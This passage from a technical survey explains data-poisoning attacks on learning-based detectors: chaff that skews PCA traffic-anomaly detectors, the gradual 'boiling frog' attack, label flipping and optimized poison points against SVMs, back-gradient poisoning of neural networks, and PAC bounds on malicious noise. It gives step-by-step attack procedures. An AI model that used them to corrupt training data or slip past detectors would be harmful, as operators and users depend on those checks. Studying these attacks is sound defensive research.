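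*Diagnosing Network-Wide Traffic Anomalies* (Lakhina, Crovella and Diot, 2004) proposed such a detector for backbone networks, which carry traffic between cities or countries. The detector looks for sudden changes in traffic volume, such as the flood in a denial-of-service attack. Here, a flow is all the traffic that enters the backbone at one node and leaves it at another.

### How the detector separates normal traffic from the rest

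Operators routinely count the bytes on every link, but measuring every flow takes a lot of resources. Each link carries many flows, so a spike in one flow may barely change the link's byte count. But the spike reaches every link on the flow's route at about the same time, so analyzing all the links together can reveal it.

Let *Y* be a table of link volumes, with one row per time interval and one column per link, after subtracting each link's average. The first principal component is the direction *v*, a vector of length 1, that maximizes

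‖*Yv*‖

which makes it the direction in which the measurements vary most. Each further component is the direction of greatest variation in whatever the earlier ones leave unexplained.

Lakhina and colleagues used data from the 49 links of Sprint's European backbone and the 41 links of Abilene, a network for American universities. Three or four components captured most of the variance, because traffic on many links rises and falls together over the day. They went through the components in order and counted each as normal until they reached one whose time series contained a large spike, such as a value more than three standard deviations from the average. This gave four normal components in every dataset.

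Let *P* be the matrix whose columns are the normal components. The detector splits a new measurement *y*, again with the averages subtracted, into a normal part *PP*ᵀ*y* and a residual

*r* = *y* − *PP*ᵀ*y*

and raises an alarm if ‖*r*‖² exceeds a threshold *δ*². The threshold comes from a standard formula in industrial process control:

*δ*² = *φ*₁ · [*c* · √(2*φ*₂*h*²) / *φ*₁ + 1 + *φ*₂*h*(*h* − 1) / *φ*₁²]^(1/*h*), where *h* = 1 − 2*φ*₁*φ*₃ / (3*φ*₂²)

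Here *φ*₁ is the sum of the variances in all the directions that don't count as normal, *φ*₂ the sum of their squares and *φ*₃ the sum of their cubes. The constant *c* depends on the permitted false positive rate and is 3.09 for a rate of 0.1%. The formula assumes that traffic roughly follows a Gaussian distribution.

Lakhina and colleagues had also recorded the individual flows, so they could look for large spikes in them and check whether the detector found those spikes from the link volumes alone. In one comparison, it caught all nine in one week of Sprint data, seven of 11 in another week, and five of six in a week of Abilene data. Each week had about 1,000 intervals, and the detector raised one, zero and ten false alarms respectively. They thought most of the false alarms were real anomalies whose size their check had underestimated.

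### How chaff turns the normal direction

Suppose a network has only two links, A and B, and traffic on both rises and falls by the same amount over the day. On a graph of A against B, the measurements lie close to a diagonal line. Suppose their variance is 100 along the diagonal and 1 across it. PCA picks the diagonal, (0.71, 0.71), as the normal direction. With only one direction left over, the threshold formula reduces to about 11.2 times the variance in that direction. The variance there is 1, so the threshold is about 11.2.

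A flood that uses only link B raises that link's traffic 8 units above its average. The component of this deviation perpendicular to the diagonal is 8 × 0.71, or about 5.7. Its square is 32, so the detector raises an alarm.

An attacker can prevent this by sending chaff over link B during the training week, more when the links are busy and less when they are quiet, until traffic on link B varies three times as much as traffic on link A. The measurements then lie close to a steeper line, and PCA returns (0.32, 0.95) as the normal direction.

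| | Clean training | Training with chaff |
|---|---|---|
| Normal direction (A, B) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.32, 0.95) |
| Threshold | 11.2 | 8.9 |
| Squared residual of the flood | 32 | 6.4 |
| Alarm | Yes | No |

The threshold has fallen slightly, because the measurements lie a little closer to the new line, but the flood's residual has fallen much further. The chaff also raises the average that the detector learns for link B. Once the chaff stops, a flood has to make up that difference first, so the attacker can send more than 8 units before traffic on the link is 8 units above the learned average.

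Lakhina and colleagues gave a condition under which the detector is certain to notice a change in a flow. Let *a* be a vector with a 1 for every link on the flow's route and a 0 for every other link. The detector will notice any change larger than

2*δ* / ‖*a* − *PP*ᵀ*a*‖

The denominator, which Nelson called the residual rate, measures how much the residual grows for each unit of traffic added to the flow. In the example, the chaff lowers it from 0.71 to 0.32, which raises the flood size at which detection is certain from about 9 units to 19. If a flow lies entirely within the normal directions, its residual rate is zero and no flood is large enough to set off the alarm.

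Lakhina and colleagues had noticed that anomalies tend to be harder to detect in flows whose volume varies a lot. They treated this as a property of the network, but anyone who can send traffic along a flow can make its volume vary.

### What the attacker knows

In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues turned this weakness into an attack. They published a fuller study, *Antidote*, in 2009. Their attacker wants to send a flood of traffic across an Internet provider's backbone without setting off its detector. He controls the node where the flood will enter, either by breaking into a router or by using customers' machines connected to it. He can add traffic but can't delay or delete anyone else's. He also doesn't falsify the router's reports, because they would then conflict with those from neighboring routers.

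They compared three levels of knowledge:

- An uninformed attacker knows nothing about the traffic. In each time interval he chooses at random whether to send a fixed amount of chaff or none.
- A locally informed attacker sees the volume *x* on the link where his traffic enters. When it exceeds a level *α*, usually the link's average, he adds (*x* − *α*)^*θ*, where *θ* sets the strength of the attack. With *θ* = 1, he doubles every excess over the average.
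- A globally informed attacker knows the volume on every link, including future volumes, and can add chaff anywhere in the network. No real attacker could do this, but the case shows roughly how far the method can go.

For the globally informed attacker, they treated the choice of chaff as an optimization problem. The exact problem was too hard, so they simplified it to finding the chaff *C*, up to a fixed total, that maximizes

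‖(*Y* + *C*)*a*‖

which is the variation in the total volume on the target flow's links. One might expect it to be better to poison a very large flow that shares some links with the target, because large flows dominate the principal components. But the solution puts chaff only on the target flow's own links. A locally informed attacker already sends his chaff there, so all he lacks is the information to time it perfectly. The simplification assumes that traffic varies equally in all the normal directions, however, which isn't true of real networks.

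### One week of chaff

The researchers tested the attack on Abilene traffic from 2004. The network had 12 nodes by then and therefore 144 flows, counting those that enter and leave at the same node. The data contains each flow's volume at five-minute intervals, or 2,016 measurements per flow a week. They trained the detector on one week in August and tested it on the next. They chose these weeks, which favored the defender, because the detector missed the fewest attacks in them.

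They poisoned one flow at a time during the training week and then simulated a flood in each five-minute interval of the test week. Each flood set the flow's volume to 120 million bytes, 1.5 times the cutoff that Lakhina and colleagues had used for a large anomaly on Abilene. With 144 flows, this came to about 290,000 simulated floods for each amount of chaff.

Without chaff, the detector missed 3.67% of the floods. When locally informed chaff raised the average traffic on the flow's links by 10%, the detector missed 28%. Globally informed chaff of the same volume raised this to 38%, and with 30% extra traffic the detector missed more than 90%. Uninformed chaff had the smallest effect. In the 2008 paper, locally informed chaff had a somewhat weaker effect, raising the miss rate from 4% to 24% with 10% extra traffic.

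The 10% increase is measured against all the traffic on the links, so it is larger than it sounds. Each flow on Abilene used 4.5 links on average, and the data covers 54 links (counting each direction separately, along with the connections into and out of each node). The average link therefore carried about 12 flows, and 10% of its traffic is slightly more than the volume of an average flow. An operator who measured flows directly would probably notice one doubling. The attack is hard to see mainly because operators measure only the total traffic on each link, which is also why they use PCA.

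It is also unclear how long an attacker could stay hidden. The false negative rate is an average over separate five-minute floods, and an hour-long flood has to escape detection 12 times in a row. This may be easy if the missed floods are concentrated in a few badly poisoned flows, and very unlikely if they are spread evenly, but the averages don't show which is the case. Rubinstein and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could try again, though each failed attempt alerts the operator.

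Changing the detector's settings doesn't solve the problem. Nelson compared detection and false positive rates at every possible threshold. With 10% locally informed chaff, the trade-off between them was much worse than on clean data, and with 20% the detector was on average close to random guessing. Rubinstein and colleagues also found that using more principal components didn't help.

An attacker could have hidden a flood in either of the two flows between Chicago and Los Angeles without poisoning, because their residual rates were low in the clean data. For 99% of flows, however, the residual rate was above 1 in at least half of the 24 weeks of data. (The rate can exceed 1 because each unit of traffic counts once on every link it crosses.) Poisoning lets an attacker choose a target instead of depending on one of the few weak spots.

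### The boiling frog attack

The detector retrains every week, after removing any intervals it has flagged as anomalous. If an attacker sends a lot of chaff in the first week, the detector may discard much of it. In a "boiling frog" attack, named after the folk tale about a frog that doesn't notice its water slowly heating up, the attacker starts with a little chaff and sends more each week. Each retraining turns the normal directions slightly toward the attacker's flow, so the larger amount sent the following week still looks normal. The method suits an attacker who knows well in advance when the attack will take place, such as during an election or the Super Bowl.

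Nelson tested schedules in which the average traffic on the attacked links grew by 1%, 2%, 5% or 15% a week. The table gives the reported results for three of these schedules. The total increase is calculated assuming that the weekly increases compound.

| Weekly growth | Weeks of poisoning | Total increase in link traffic | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 22% | Over 50% |
| 5% | 3 | 16% | 50% |
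| 15% | 3 | 52% | Over 70% |

A one-week attack needed about 18% extra traffic to reach a false negative rate of 50%. Spreading the attack over several weeks therefore saves little traffic, if any. Nelson wrote that the slow attack needs "only a 5% average traffic increase spread across three weeks", which makes the saving look larger than it is. Another passage applies the growth rates to the chaff instead of the link traffic, but then the amount of chaff would hardly change under the slower schedules, which doesn't fit their steadily rising false negative rates. It makes sense that the final amount matters most, because the detector learns only from the most recent week.

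The attacker gains stealth. Under the three slower schedules, the detector flagged only about 5% of the chaff each week. Under the 15% schedule it flagged more at first, but the rate fell to the same level after about a month. By then the detector had trained on so much chaff that it treated most new chaff as normal. Removing flagged intervals before retraining is therefore a weak safeguard, because the detector flagging them is itself poisoned. Rubinstein and colleagues proposed a detector based on robust statistics instead.

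These tests used simulated traffic. Abilene's real traffic changed so much over the six months that the PCA detector often performed poorly from one week to the next, even without an attack. Nelson modeled each flow as a combination of regular cycles, random noise and occasional harmless spikes, with the same statistical properties every week. Such stable traffic is the easiest case for PCA, so if poisoning works there, the detector is unlikely to be safe on real traffic. But the simulation can't show how well the attacker could control the result on a real network. Ordinary changes in traffic might hide the attacker's chaff or turn the normal directions away from his flow again.

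### A detector that failed without an attacker

In *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, Ringberg, Soule and colleagues (2007) had already found that PCA detectors were difficult to use even when nobody was attacking them. They examined a week of traffic from November 2005 on Abilene and Geant, which connects research networks in 30 European countries. They measured how widely traffic was spread over different addresses and ports, rather than its volume, and inspected the suspected anomalies by hand to identify false alarms.

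Small changes in the number of normal components could multiply the false positive rate by three or more, and the best setting for one network didn't suit the other. Results also depended on whether the researchers grouped traffic by flow, entry router or incoming link. Coarse groups hid all but the most obvious anomalies, while very fine ones made the detector too sensitive to changes in small flows.

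Grouping by flow also requires a lot of data, because PCA needs at least as many time intervals as there are measurements in each interval. Geant's 23 routers gave 552 flows with four measurements each, or 2,208 per interval. With 15-minute intervals, the detector would have needed 23 days of traffic before it could start.

Ringberg and colleagues also found that a brief but drastic event on Geant was so large that it distorted the normal components, and the detector largely missed it. Of their findings, this comes closest to poisoning, because attackers add chaff to cause the same kind of distortion. They recommended finding and removing large anomalies before applying PCA. This would help against accidents and perhaps against a careless attacker, but a boiling frog attack avoids large jumps.

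Lakhina and colleagues had identified the responsible flow by finding the one whose extra traffic, when removed, left the smallest residual. Ringberg and colleagues also doubted that the method could reliably show where an anomaly came from. They found that the usual way of locating anomalies relied on an assumption that doesn't hold in general, and that it attributed a large share of the alarms to a small set of locations.

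These problems limit the practical importance of the poisoning results. The attacks succeeded against a well-configured detector tested in its best weeks. On a network where the detector already fails from week to week, an attacker may not need to poison it.

### From principal components to neural networks

Later researchers often replaced PCA with an autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress its input and then reconstruct it. This detector raises an alarm when the reconstruction error is large, just as the PCA detector does when the squared residual is large. If it also retrains on recent data, an attacker could try to poison it slowly in the same way.

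Moshe Kravchik and Asaf Shabtai tried this on autoencoder detectors for industrial control systems, which run equipment in factories and utilities, and found them harder to poison. They later published a broader study with two other researchers, *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (2022).

One possible explanation is that PCA is linear. Once its normal directions include the target flow, large changes in that flow fit the model as well as small ones, so moderate chaff during training can let a much larger flood go undetected later. An autoencoder that has learned to reconstruct small disturbances may still reconstruct large ones badly. The attacker might then have to add training traffic almost as extreme as the attack itself, and the detector would be more likely to flag that traffic.

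Industrial detectors are also harder for an attacker to reach. Anyone on the Internet can send traffic to a network detector, but to influence a detector that learns from a factory's sensors, an attacker must first control a sensor or the connection that carries its readings. The resistance of industrial detectors is therefore only weak evidence that an autoencoder trained on Internet traffic would be equally hard to poison.

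## From hand-made tricks to optimization: poisoning support vector machines

Most of the attacks described so far began when someone studied one system and found a weak spot, such as Polygraph's greedy clustering. Rubinstein and colleagues calculated the best chaff for their best-informed attacker, but their formula applied only to PCA. Between 2011 and 2017, researchers developed a more general method, in which the attacker specifies the errors he wants and computes the training data that will cause them. They applied it first to support vector machines (SVMs).

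### How an SVM draws its boundary

An SVM separates two classes, such as attacks and ordinary traffic, whose training points carry the labels +1 and −1. For a point *x* it computes

*f*(*x*) = *w* · *x* + *b*

and predicts the class from the sign. The boundary is where *f* is zero. Many boundaries may separate the same training data, and the SVM chooses the one with the widest margin, the empty strip between the classes. The edges of the strip are where *f* equals +1 and −1, and its width is 2/‖*w*‖.

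Real classes overlap, so the SVM lets some points break the margin at a price called the hinge loss. For a point with label *y* it is max(0, 1 − *y* · *f*(*x*)). A point labeled +1 costs nothing if *f* is 2, costs 0.6 if *f* is 0.4, and costs 2 if *f* is −1. Training minimizes

½‖*w*‖² + *C* · (sum of the hinge losses)

where *C* sets how much violations matter compared with a wide margin.

The result has another form that matters more to an attacker:

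*f*(*x*) = Σ *α*ᵢ *y*ᵢ *K*(*x*ᵢ, *x*) + *b*

Each training point has a weight *α*ᵢ between 0 and *C*. Points outside the strip on their own side have weight 0, points on an edge have a weight between 0 and *C*, and points inside the strip or on the wrong side have weight *C*. The points with nonzero weight, called support vectors, determine the boundary, so removing the others would not change it. There may be only a few support vectors. A mislabeled point on the wrong side therefore gets the maximum weight.

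The kernel *K* measures how similar two points are. The linear kernel is the dot product and gives a straight boundary. The RBF kernel, exp(−*γ*‖*x* − *z*‖²), falls toward zero as two points move apart and allows curved boundaries.

### Which labels to flip

The simplest way to put points on the wrong side is to change the labels of existing ones. Some systems give outsiders a chance to do this. PDFRate, an online detector of malicious PDF files, let users confirm or correct its verdicts, and some spam filters learn from user reports.

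Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011), in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, showed that an attacker could mislead an SVM by flipping training labels. Their method generated many sets of flips and kept the most damaging one. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2022; first published in a journal in 2015), in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, explained how this method chose which labels to flip. It favored points that the SVM classified confidently, because flipping their labels takes them from no weight to a large one. It also favored flips that would turn the boundary in the same direction, so that their effects didn't cancel out.

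Finding the best set of labels to flip is much harder. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, tried to find the best 20 flips among 300 labels by checking all combinations, of which there are more than 7 × 10³⁰. They gave up after a month on a 12-core workstation. Their alternative, ALFA, looks for labels that the original classifier fits badly but a classifier trained on them fits well. It alternates between training a classifier on the current labels and choosing new flips to suit that classifier. This usually took five to ten rounds, or about three seconds for 300 points.

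On two artificial datasets with 100 training points, ALFA flipped 20 labels and raised the error of an RBF SVM from 3.2% to 32.4% on one and from 5.1% to 40.8% on the other. Flipping 20 labels at random made almost no difference. Xiao and colleagues then measured how many labels an attacker would have to flip on ten real datasets to make the SVM no better than random guessing. The table shows results for five of these datasets, with 200 training points each. "Furthest first" means flipping the points furthest from the boundary.

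| Dataset | Random flips, RBF | Furthest first, RBF | ALFA, RBF | ALFA, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| covtype | 6.6% | 4.3% | 2.2% | 22.6% |
| seismic | 24.0% | 13.5% | 7.4% | 28.7% |
| a9a | 31.5% | 18.8% | 12.0% | 29.8% |
| dna | 40.9% | 31.6% | 17.0% | 44.2% |
| satimage | 41.8% | 28.7% | 22.3% | 25.5% |

The lowest figures make the attack look stronger than it was. On covtype, the RBF SVM was already wrong at least 35% of the time before the attack, so there was less accuracy to destroy. The attack needed the most flips where the SVM had been most accurate. Small training sets also helped the attacker. With an RBF kernel on covtype, he had to flip 1.4% of the labels in a training set of 100, but 3.9% in a set of 300. Against linear SVMs, ALFA was often no better than the crude furthest-first rule.

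Earlier theory had suggested that kernels with bounded values, such as RBF, make an SVM more robust to small changes in its data. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues found that the RBF kernel was usually the less robust choice against label flips. They explained that bounding the kernel limits the effect of extreme feature values, but an attacker who flips labels doesn't need extreme values. A curved boundary is also easier to bend. In one of their tests, flipping 10% of 200 labels raised the error of an RBF SVM from 2.5% to 21.75%. On real data with 500 training points, flipping 20% of the labels raised the error close to 50%, while random and other simple flips rarely raised it to 30%.

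Biggio and colleagues' 2011 paper also proposed a defense, which corrects the kernel values between training points by treating every label as uncertain. If each label is wrong with probability *μ*, independently of the others, the product of two labels is on average only (1 − 2*μ*)² times its true value. The learner therefore multiplies the kernel value for each pair of different points by that factor, which reduces it by 36% if *μ* is 10%. This spreads the weight over more training points, so each one has less influence. But an attacker doesn't flip labels independently. When Xiao, Xiao and Eckert tested the corrected SVM, it handled random flips but still did very badly against ALFA.

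### Computing the most harmful point to add

Someone who sends traffic to a detector usually can't change the labels of data it already has, but he can add new data. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, asked where he should put a single new point. The attacker fixes its label *y*_c and looks for the position *x*_c that maximizes

*L*(*x*_c) = Σ max(0, 1 − *y*ₖ · *f*(*x*ₖ))

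where the sum runs over a separate set of held-out points and *f* is the SVM trained on the clean data plus (*x*_c, *y*_c). This is a problem within a problem, known as bilevel optimization. The attacker maximizes the loss, but every position he considers changes the training problem that the learner solves.

With two features, he could try every position on a grid and retrain each time. With hundreds he needs to know which way is uphill, and so how the trained SVM responds when *x*_c moves a little. The conditions that any trained SVM satisfies provide the answer. Let *g*ᵢ = *y*ᵢ *f*(*x*ᵢ) − 1. Then

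- *α*ᵢ = 0 if *g*ᵢ > 0 (outside the strip),
- 0 < *α*ᵢ < *C* if *g*ᵢ = 0 (on the edge),
- *α*ᵢ = *C* if *g*ᵢ < 0 (inside the strip or on the wrong side),

and the sum of all *y*ᵢ*α*ᵢ is zero. Suppose *x*_c moves so little that no point changes group. The weights at 0 and *C* then stay where they are. Only *b* and the weights of the edge points can change, and they have to change in a way that keeps those points on the edge:

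*Q*ₛₛ d*α* + d*Q*_sc *α*_c + *y*ₛ d*b* = 0 and *y*ₛ · d*α* = 0

Here *Q*ᵢⱼ stands for *y*ᵢ*y*ⱼ*K*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ), and *s* for the edge points. The middle term of the first equation is the direct effect of moving the attack point, and the other two are the SVM's adjustment to it. There are as many equations as unknowns, so solving them gives d*α* and d*b*. For each held-out point *k*, the change is then

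d*g*ₖ = *Q*ₖₛ d*α* + d*Q*ₖ_c *α*_c + *y*ₖ d*b*

and the change in the loss is minus the sum of these over all held-out points that currently have a loss. (The final formula in the paper leaves out the minus sign.) The attack point's position affects this result only through d*Q*, so the method works for any kernel with a derivative.

The attack then goes as follows:

1. Train an SVM on the clean data.
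2. Copy a point from the class under attack and give it the other label.
3. Update the SVM to include this point.
4. Calculate the uphill direction and move the point a small, fixed distance that way.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the loss hardly changes or the point reaches a set limit.

The steps have to be small because the calculation fails when a point changes group. If the attack point starts too close to the class whose label it carries, its weight may drop to zero, and the attack stalls because moving the point no longer has any effect. The loss can also have several peaks, so the method may stop at a low one.

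### A two-dimensional case

An invented training set has ten positive points at (1, 0), ten negative points at (−1, 0) and one more positive point at (2, 1). With *C* = 0.1, the clean SVM has *w* = (1, 0) and *b* = 0, so its boundary is the vertical axis.

The attacker copies the point at (2, 1) and labels the copy negative. The copy is on the wrong side of the boundary, so it has the full weight of 0.1. The points at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) must stay on the edges of the strip, which fixes *b* and the first component of *w*, but the boundary can still tilt. If the attack point is at height *h*, the conditions above give *w* = (1, −0.1*h*).

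Suppose the held-out set has positive points at (1, 3) and (1, −3) and negative ones at (−1, 3) and (−1, −3). Their total loss is 0.6*h*, so the attacker moves his point straight up, since moving it sideways would not increase the loss. When his point is at its starting height of 1, the boundary tilts by less than 6 degrees and the SVM still classifies all four held-out points correctly. At height 4, the boundary tilts by 22 degrees and the SVM misclassifies two of them.

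Biggio and colleagues tried the attack on two classes, each a round cloud of 25 training points, with centers three units apart and 500 held-out points per class. With a linear kernel, the loss can keep growing as the attack point moves away, so they confined the point to a square, and it ended up in a corner. With an RBF kernel, the point stopped at a peak in the loss, where the classification error was also the highest in the area they had mapped.

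### One bad image in a hundred

They then trained linear SVMs on MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. Each SVM learned to tell apart one pair of digits (7 and 1, 9 and 8, or 4 and 0) from 100 training images, and the attacker used 500 more images to measure the loss. In the runs they showed, adding a single optimized image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Copying an image and changing its label, without optimizing it, raised the error much less.

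This is a striking result for about 1% of the training data, but the runs were favorable. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) reported in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* that they ran the attack from five starting points and kept the best result. The training set was also tiny for the number of pixels. With a hundred images in 784 dimensions, the boundary was free to tilt in hundreds of directions, rather than the one direction that the edge points left open in the two-dimensional case.

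Biggio and colleagues added several poisoned images by optimizing them one after another, all with the same label. The error, averaged over many random training sets, rose steadily with the share of poisoned images. It also varied a lot from run to run, which they attributed to the small datasets.

### What the attacker needs

The attacker must know the training data, the features, the kernel and *C*. Biggio and colleagues admitted that knowing the training data is generally unrealistic and described their results as a worst case. They suggested that an attacker could instead collect similar data and optimize against that. For an intrusion detector, Biggio, Corona and colleagues thought this might be as easy as recording network traffic, but they left testing it to future work. A poisoning point optimized on different data may lose much of its effect if the SVM changes a lot when one of its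 100 training points moves.

The attacker also has to get the label he wants. He can often do this when a crude filter labels the data, as in Autograph. When people label it, as for many spam filters, he can send any message he likes but can't make them label it legitimate. Biggio and colleagues called this an important practical limitation.

The attacker then has to turn the optimized point into something he can send. With digits this is trivial, because any set of pixel values is an image. With web requests, Kloft and Laskov had found that no real request may match the calculated point. Biggio, Corona and colleagues suggested altering a real object at each step so that its features come as close as possible to the calculated ones.

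Optimized points may also be easy to spot. In the artificial test, the point was in the corner of the square, far from both clouds, where an outlier filter might well remove it. The optimized digits were less obvious, although they were blurred. The 7 labeled as a 1 had a straighter foot, which made it look more like a 1. The 2012 method has nothing to keep points inconspicuous except the limits the attacker sets.

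### From one classifier to many

Biggio and colleagues wrote that earlier work had poisoned only simple anomaly detectors, but this overlooks the 2006 attacks on signature generators. Their attack was new in that little of it depended on the SVM. An attacker needs a loss he wants to increase and a set of equations that the trained model satisfies. If he can differentiate both, he can calculate how to move his data to increase the loss. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, gave the paper its *Test of Time Award* (2022), which goes to a paper from ten years earlier. The committee called it one of the earliest and most impactful papers on poisoning, according to AIhub's *#ICML2022 Test of time award announced* (2022).

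Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, stated the problem in a general form. They came to it from machine teaching, which Zhu (2015), in *Machine Teaching*, defined as finding the best training set for a given learning algorithm and target model. A teacher designs lessons so that a student ends up with the right idea, and a poisoner does the same with a wrong one. The attacker changes the original data *D*₀ into the data *D* that minimizes

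*R*(*θ*) + *E*(*D*, *D*₀)

where *θ* is the model that the learner produces from *D*. The first term measures how far that model is from what the attacker wants, and the second how much he had to change. He can therefore aim for a particular wrong model instead of as many errors as possible, and he pays for conspicuous changes.

The best attack depends heavily on the choice of *E*, as their simplest example shows. From 1900 to 2000, the number of days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year fell by about 0.1 per year. The attacker wants to hide this warming trend from someone who fits a straight line to the data. If *E* is the sum of the squared changes, the best attack alters nearly every year slightly. If the decline is exactly 0.1 days per year, it takes up to five days off the early years and adds up to five to the late ones. If *E* is the sum of the absolute changes, the best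 attack adds about 170 days to the last year and leaves the others alone. Both attacks make the fitted line flat, but anyone looking at the data would notice the second.

Mei and Zhu also attacked an SVM that predicted the quality of 1,600 wines, making alcohol content appear to be the only factor that mattered. Their method changed the data 28% less than a simple alternative did. They also made a spam filter trained on 4,601 emails ignore the word "credit", with about 40% less change than deleting the word from every email. In both cases the attacker could rewrite the features of every training example, which takes far more access than just being able to send traffic. Their solution requires values that can change smoothly, so it doesn't cover label flips.

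### Reaching neural networks

These attacks require solving a system of equations with one unknown for each of the model's parameters, and they work only if the learner has solved its training problem almost exactly, because otherwise the equations don't hold. Neural network training usually stops before it reaches an exact solution, and even a small network may have 450,000 parameters, for which the matrix in those equations would have about 200 billion entries. Some researchers got around these problems by freezing all but the last layer of a network and poisoning that layer as if it were a simple classifier.

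Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, avoided the equations by treating training as it happens in practice, as a fixed number of small updates to the parameters. Moving a poisoned point changes each update slightly, and these changes add up to the final effect. The method totals them by working backward from the trained model, one update at a time. Storing the parameters from every update would take too much memory, so it recovers them by running the updates in reverse. The amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of updates, and 60 to 200 updates were enough in most of the experiments.

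The experiments used three classifiers, each trained on 100 emails. When the attacker controlled 15% of the training data, the two linear classifiers reached error rates of up to 30% and the small neural network up to 25%. Poisoned emails computed for one linear classifier did about as much harm to the other, but less to the neural network. Emails computed for the neural network did much less harm to the linear classifiers. An attacker who doesn't know the learning algorithm may therefore still succeed, though the attacker in these tests had the real training data.

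Poisoning just under 6% of a set of 1,000 images of all ten digits almost doubled the error of a linear classifier, a much smaller effect per image than in the 2012 experiment. The attacker could also choose which mistake the classifier made. With less than 4% of the images poisoned, the share of 8s misclassified rose from about 20% to 50%, mostly as 3s.

The attack was less successful against a deep network. The target was a convolutional network, the standard design for images, with more than 450,000 parameters, trained on 1,000 images to recognize three digits. Ten poisoned images raised its error only slightly, and the increase was not significant. The same number raised a linear classifier's error from 2% to 4.3%. Images computed for the linear classifier had no effect on the network. Muñoz-González and colleagues called the test a proof of concept, and it poisoned only 1% of the data,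 but the result suggested that raising a deep network's overall error would take a lot of poisoned data. Much of the later work set the attacker a narrower goal, such as planting a backdoor.

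## How much bad data a learner can withstand: the theory

The attacks described so far defeated particular learners at particular poisoning rates. Since the 1980s, learning theorists had been asking how much bad data a learner could withstand, whatever its algorithm.

In 1984 Leslie Valiant proposed the PAC (probably approximately correct) model of learning. A learner receives random, correctly labeled examples and must, with high probability, find a rule that mislabels less than a share *e* of new examples from the same source. A year later Valiant added malicious errors to the model. For each example the learner receives, there is a probability *η* that an adversary can replace it with anything he likes, including a mislabeled example.

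Kearns and Li (1988), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, worked out how much harm this adversary can do. He knows the correct rule, the source of the examples and the current state of the learner's program, and he has unlimited computing power. He controls only some of the examples and can't change the rest, which are correct.

### Two rules, one set of data

Kearns and Li proved that no learner can guarantee an error below *e* once the malicious rate reaches *e*/(1 + *e*), because at that rate the adversary can make two different rules produce identical data.

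Suppose 5% of a network's requests are of an unusual type. Under rule A they are attacks, under rule B they are harmless, and the rules agree about everything else. The learner gets 10,000 correctly labeled examples, including 500 of the unusual type. The adversary adds 500 more of that type with the wrong label. Whichever rule is true, the training data then contains 500 unusual requests labeled as attacks and 500 labeled as harmless. The learner must classify such requests one way or the other, and under one of the two rules it will be wrong about all of them, an error rate of 5%. The adversary needed 500 of the 10,500 examples, or about 4.8%.

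In general, honest examples of the unusual type make up (1 − *η*) · *e* of the data, and the adversary has to match them:

*η* = (1 − *η*) · *e*, so *η* = *e* / (1 + *e*)

If he controls more than this, he can leave some of his examples unchanged. For an error below 1%, the limit is about 0.99%. More data doesn't help the learner, and neither does more computing power. (In Kearns and Li's version, the learner can ask for attacks and harmless examples separately, so the proof needs two unusual types of request, but the idea is the same.)

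Equivalently, at a malicious rate of *η*, the learner's worst-case error is at least *η*/(1 − *η*). Kloft and Laskov's limit on how far an attacker can move a centroid has the same form for a similar reason.

Random mistakes are much less harmful than malicious ones. If each label is wrong with the same probability, independently of the others, many learners can reach any accuracy as long as that probability is below 50%. The label for every type of request is still correct more often than not, whereas a malicious adversary can concentrate all his errors on one type. Polygraph fits this pattern, since it tolerates random noise but fails against decoys.

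The limit is even lower for a learner that sees only attack samples. Suppose a worm requires one particular token out of 11, and each of the other ten is missing from 0.5% of its copies, never two at once. The adversary adds samples that lack only the required token, making up about 0.5% of the pool, so that this token is missing as often as each of the others. A signature that demands all 11 tokens misses 5% of worm copies. To do better, the learner has to drop a token, but it can't tell from the data which one is safe to drop. With *n* candidate tokens and a target error rate of *e*, Kearns and Li's limit for such learners is below *e*/(*n* − 1), so with 100 tokens and a 5% target, one bad sample in 2,000 is enough. Innocuous samples can therefore add a lot of robustness, provided the attacker hasn't poisoned them as well.

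### Letting the adversary pick his examples

In the malicious noise model, the adversary can corrupt only examples selected at random. Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (1999), in *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise*, studied an adversary who sees the whole sample before choosing which examples to corrupt.

This doubles the damage. Suppose the unusual requests make up 1,000 of 10,000 examples, and the adversary may change 5% of the data. He flips the labels of 500 unusual requests, so half of them carry each label, whichever rule is true. The learner's error can then be 10%, or 2*η*, compared with about 5.3% for malicious noise at the same rate. To guarantee an error below 5%, the defender has to keep the rate of nasty noise under 2.5%, and to guarantee one below 1%, under 0.5%.

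The malicious noise model fits an outsider who can send traffic but can't alter other people's traffic better than the nasty noise model does, which fits an attacker who can edit a dataset. In the label-flipping attack ALFA, for example, the attacker examined all the labels before choosing which ones to change.

These limits assume that the learned rule always gives the same answer to the same input. If it tosses a coin for each unusual request, its expected error is halved, whichever of the two possible rules is correct. Kearns and Li wrote that their results also hold for rules that toss coins, but this shows that the limit doesn't. In 1999, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues found a randomized learner that reduced the error to 6/7 of the usual limit with a reasonable amount of data. In *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, Blanc (2026) reduced it to half the usual limit for malicious noise, which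 is the best possible, and to 1.5*η* for nasty noise.

A detector that relies on random choices is a poor defense because an intruder can resend a blocked exploit. Blanc also showed that a fixed rule can achieve these lower errors if no single input makes up a noticeable share of the data. This may not help a detector that checks only which of a few tokens a flow contains, because it treats all flows with the same tokens as one very common input.

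### Possible in principle, but not in practice

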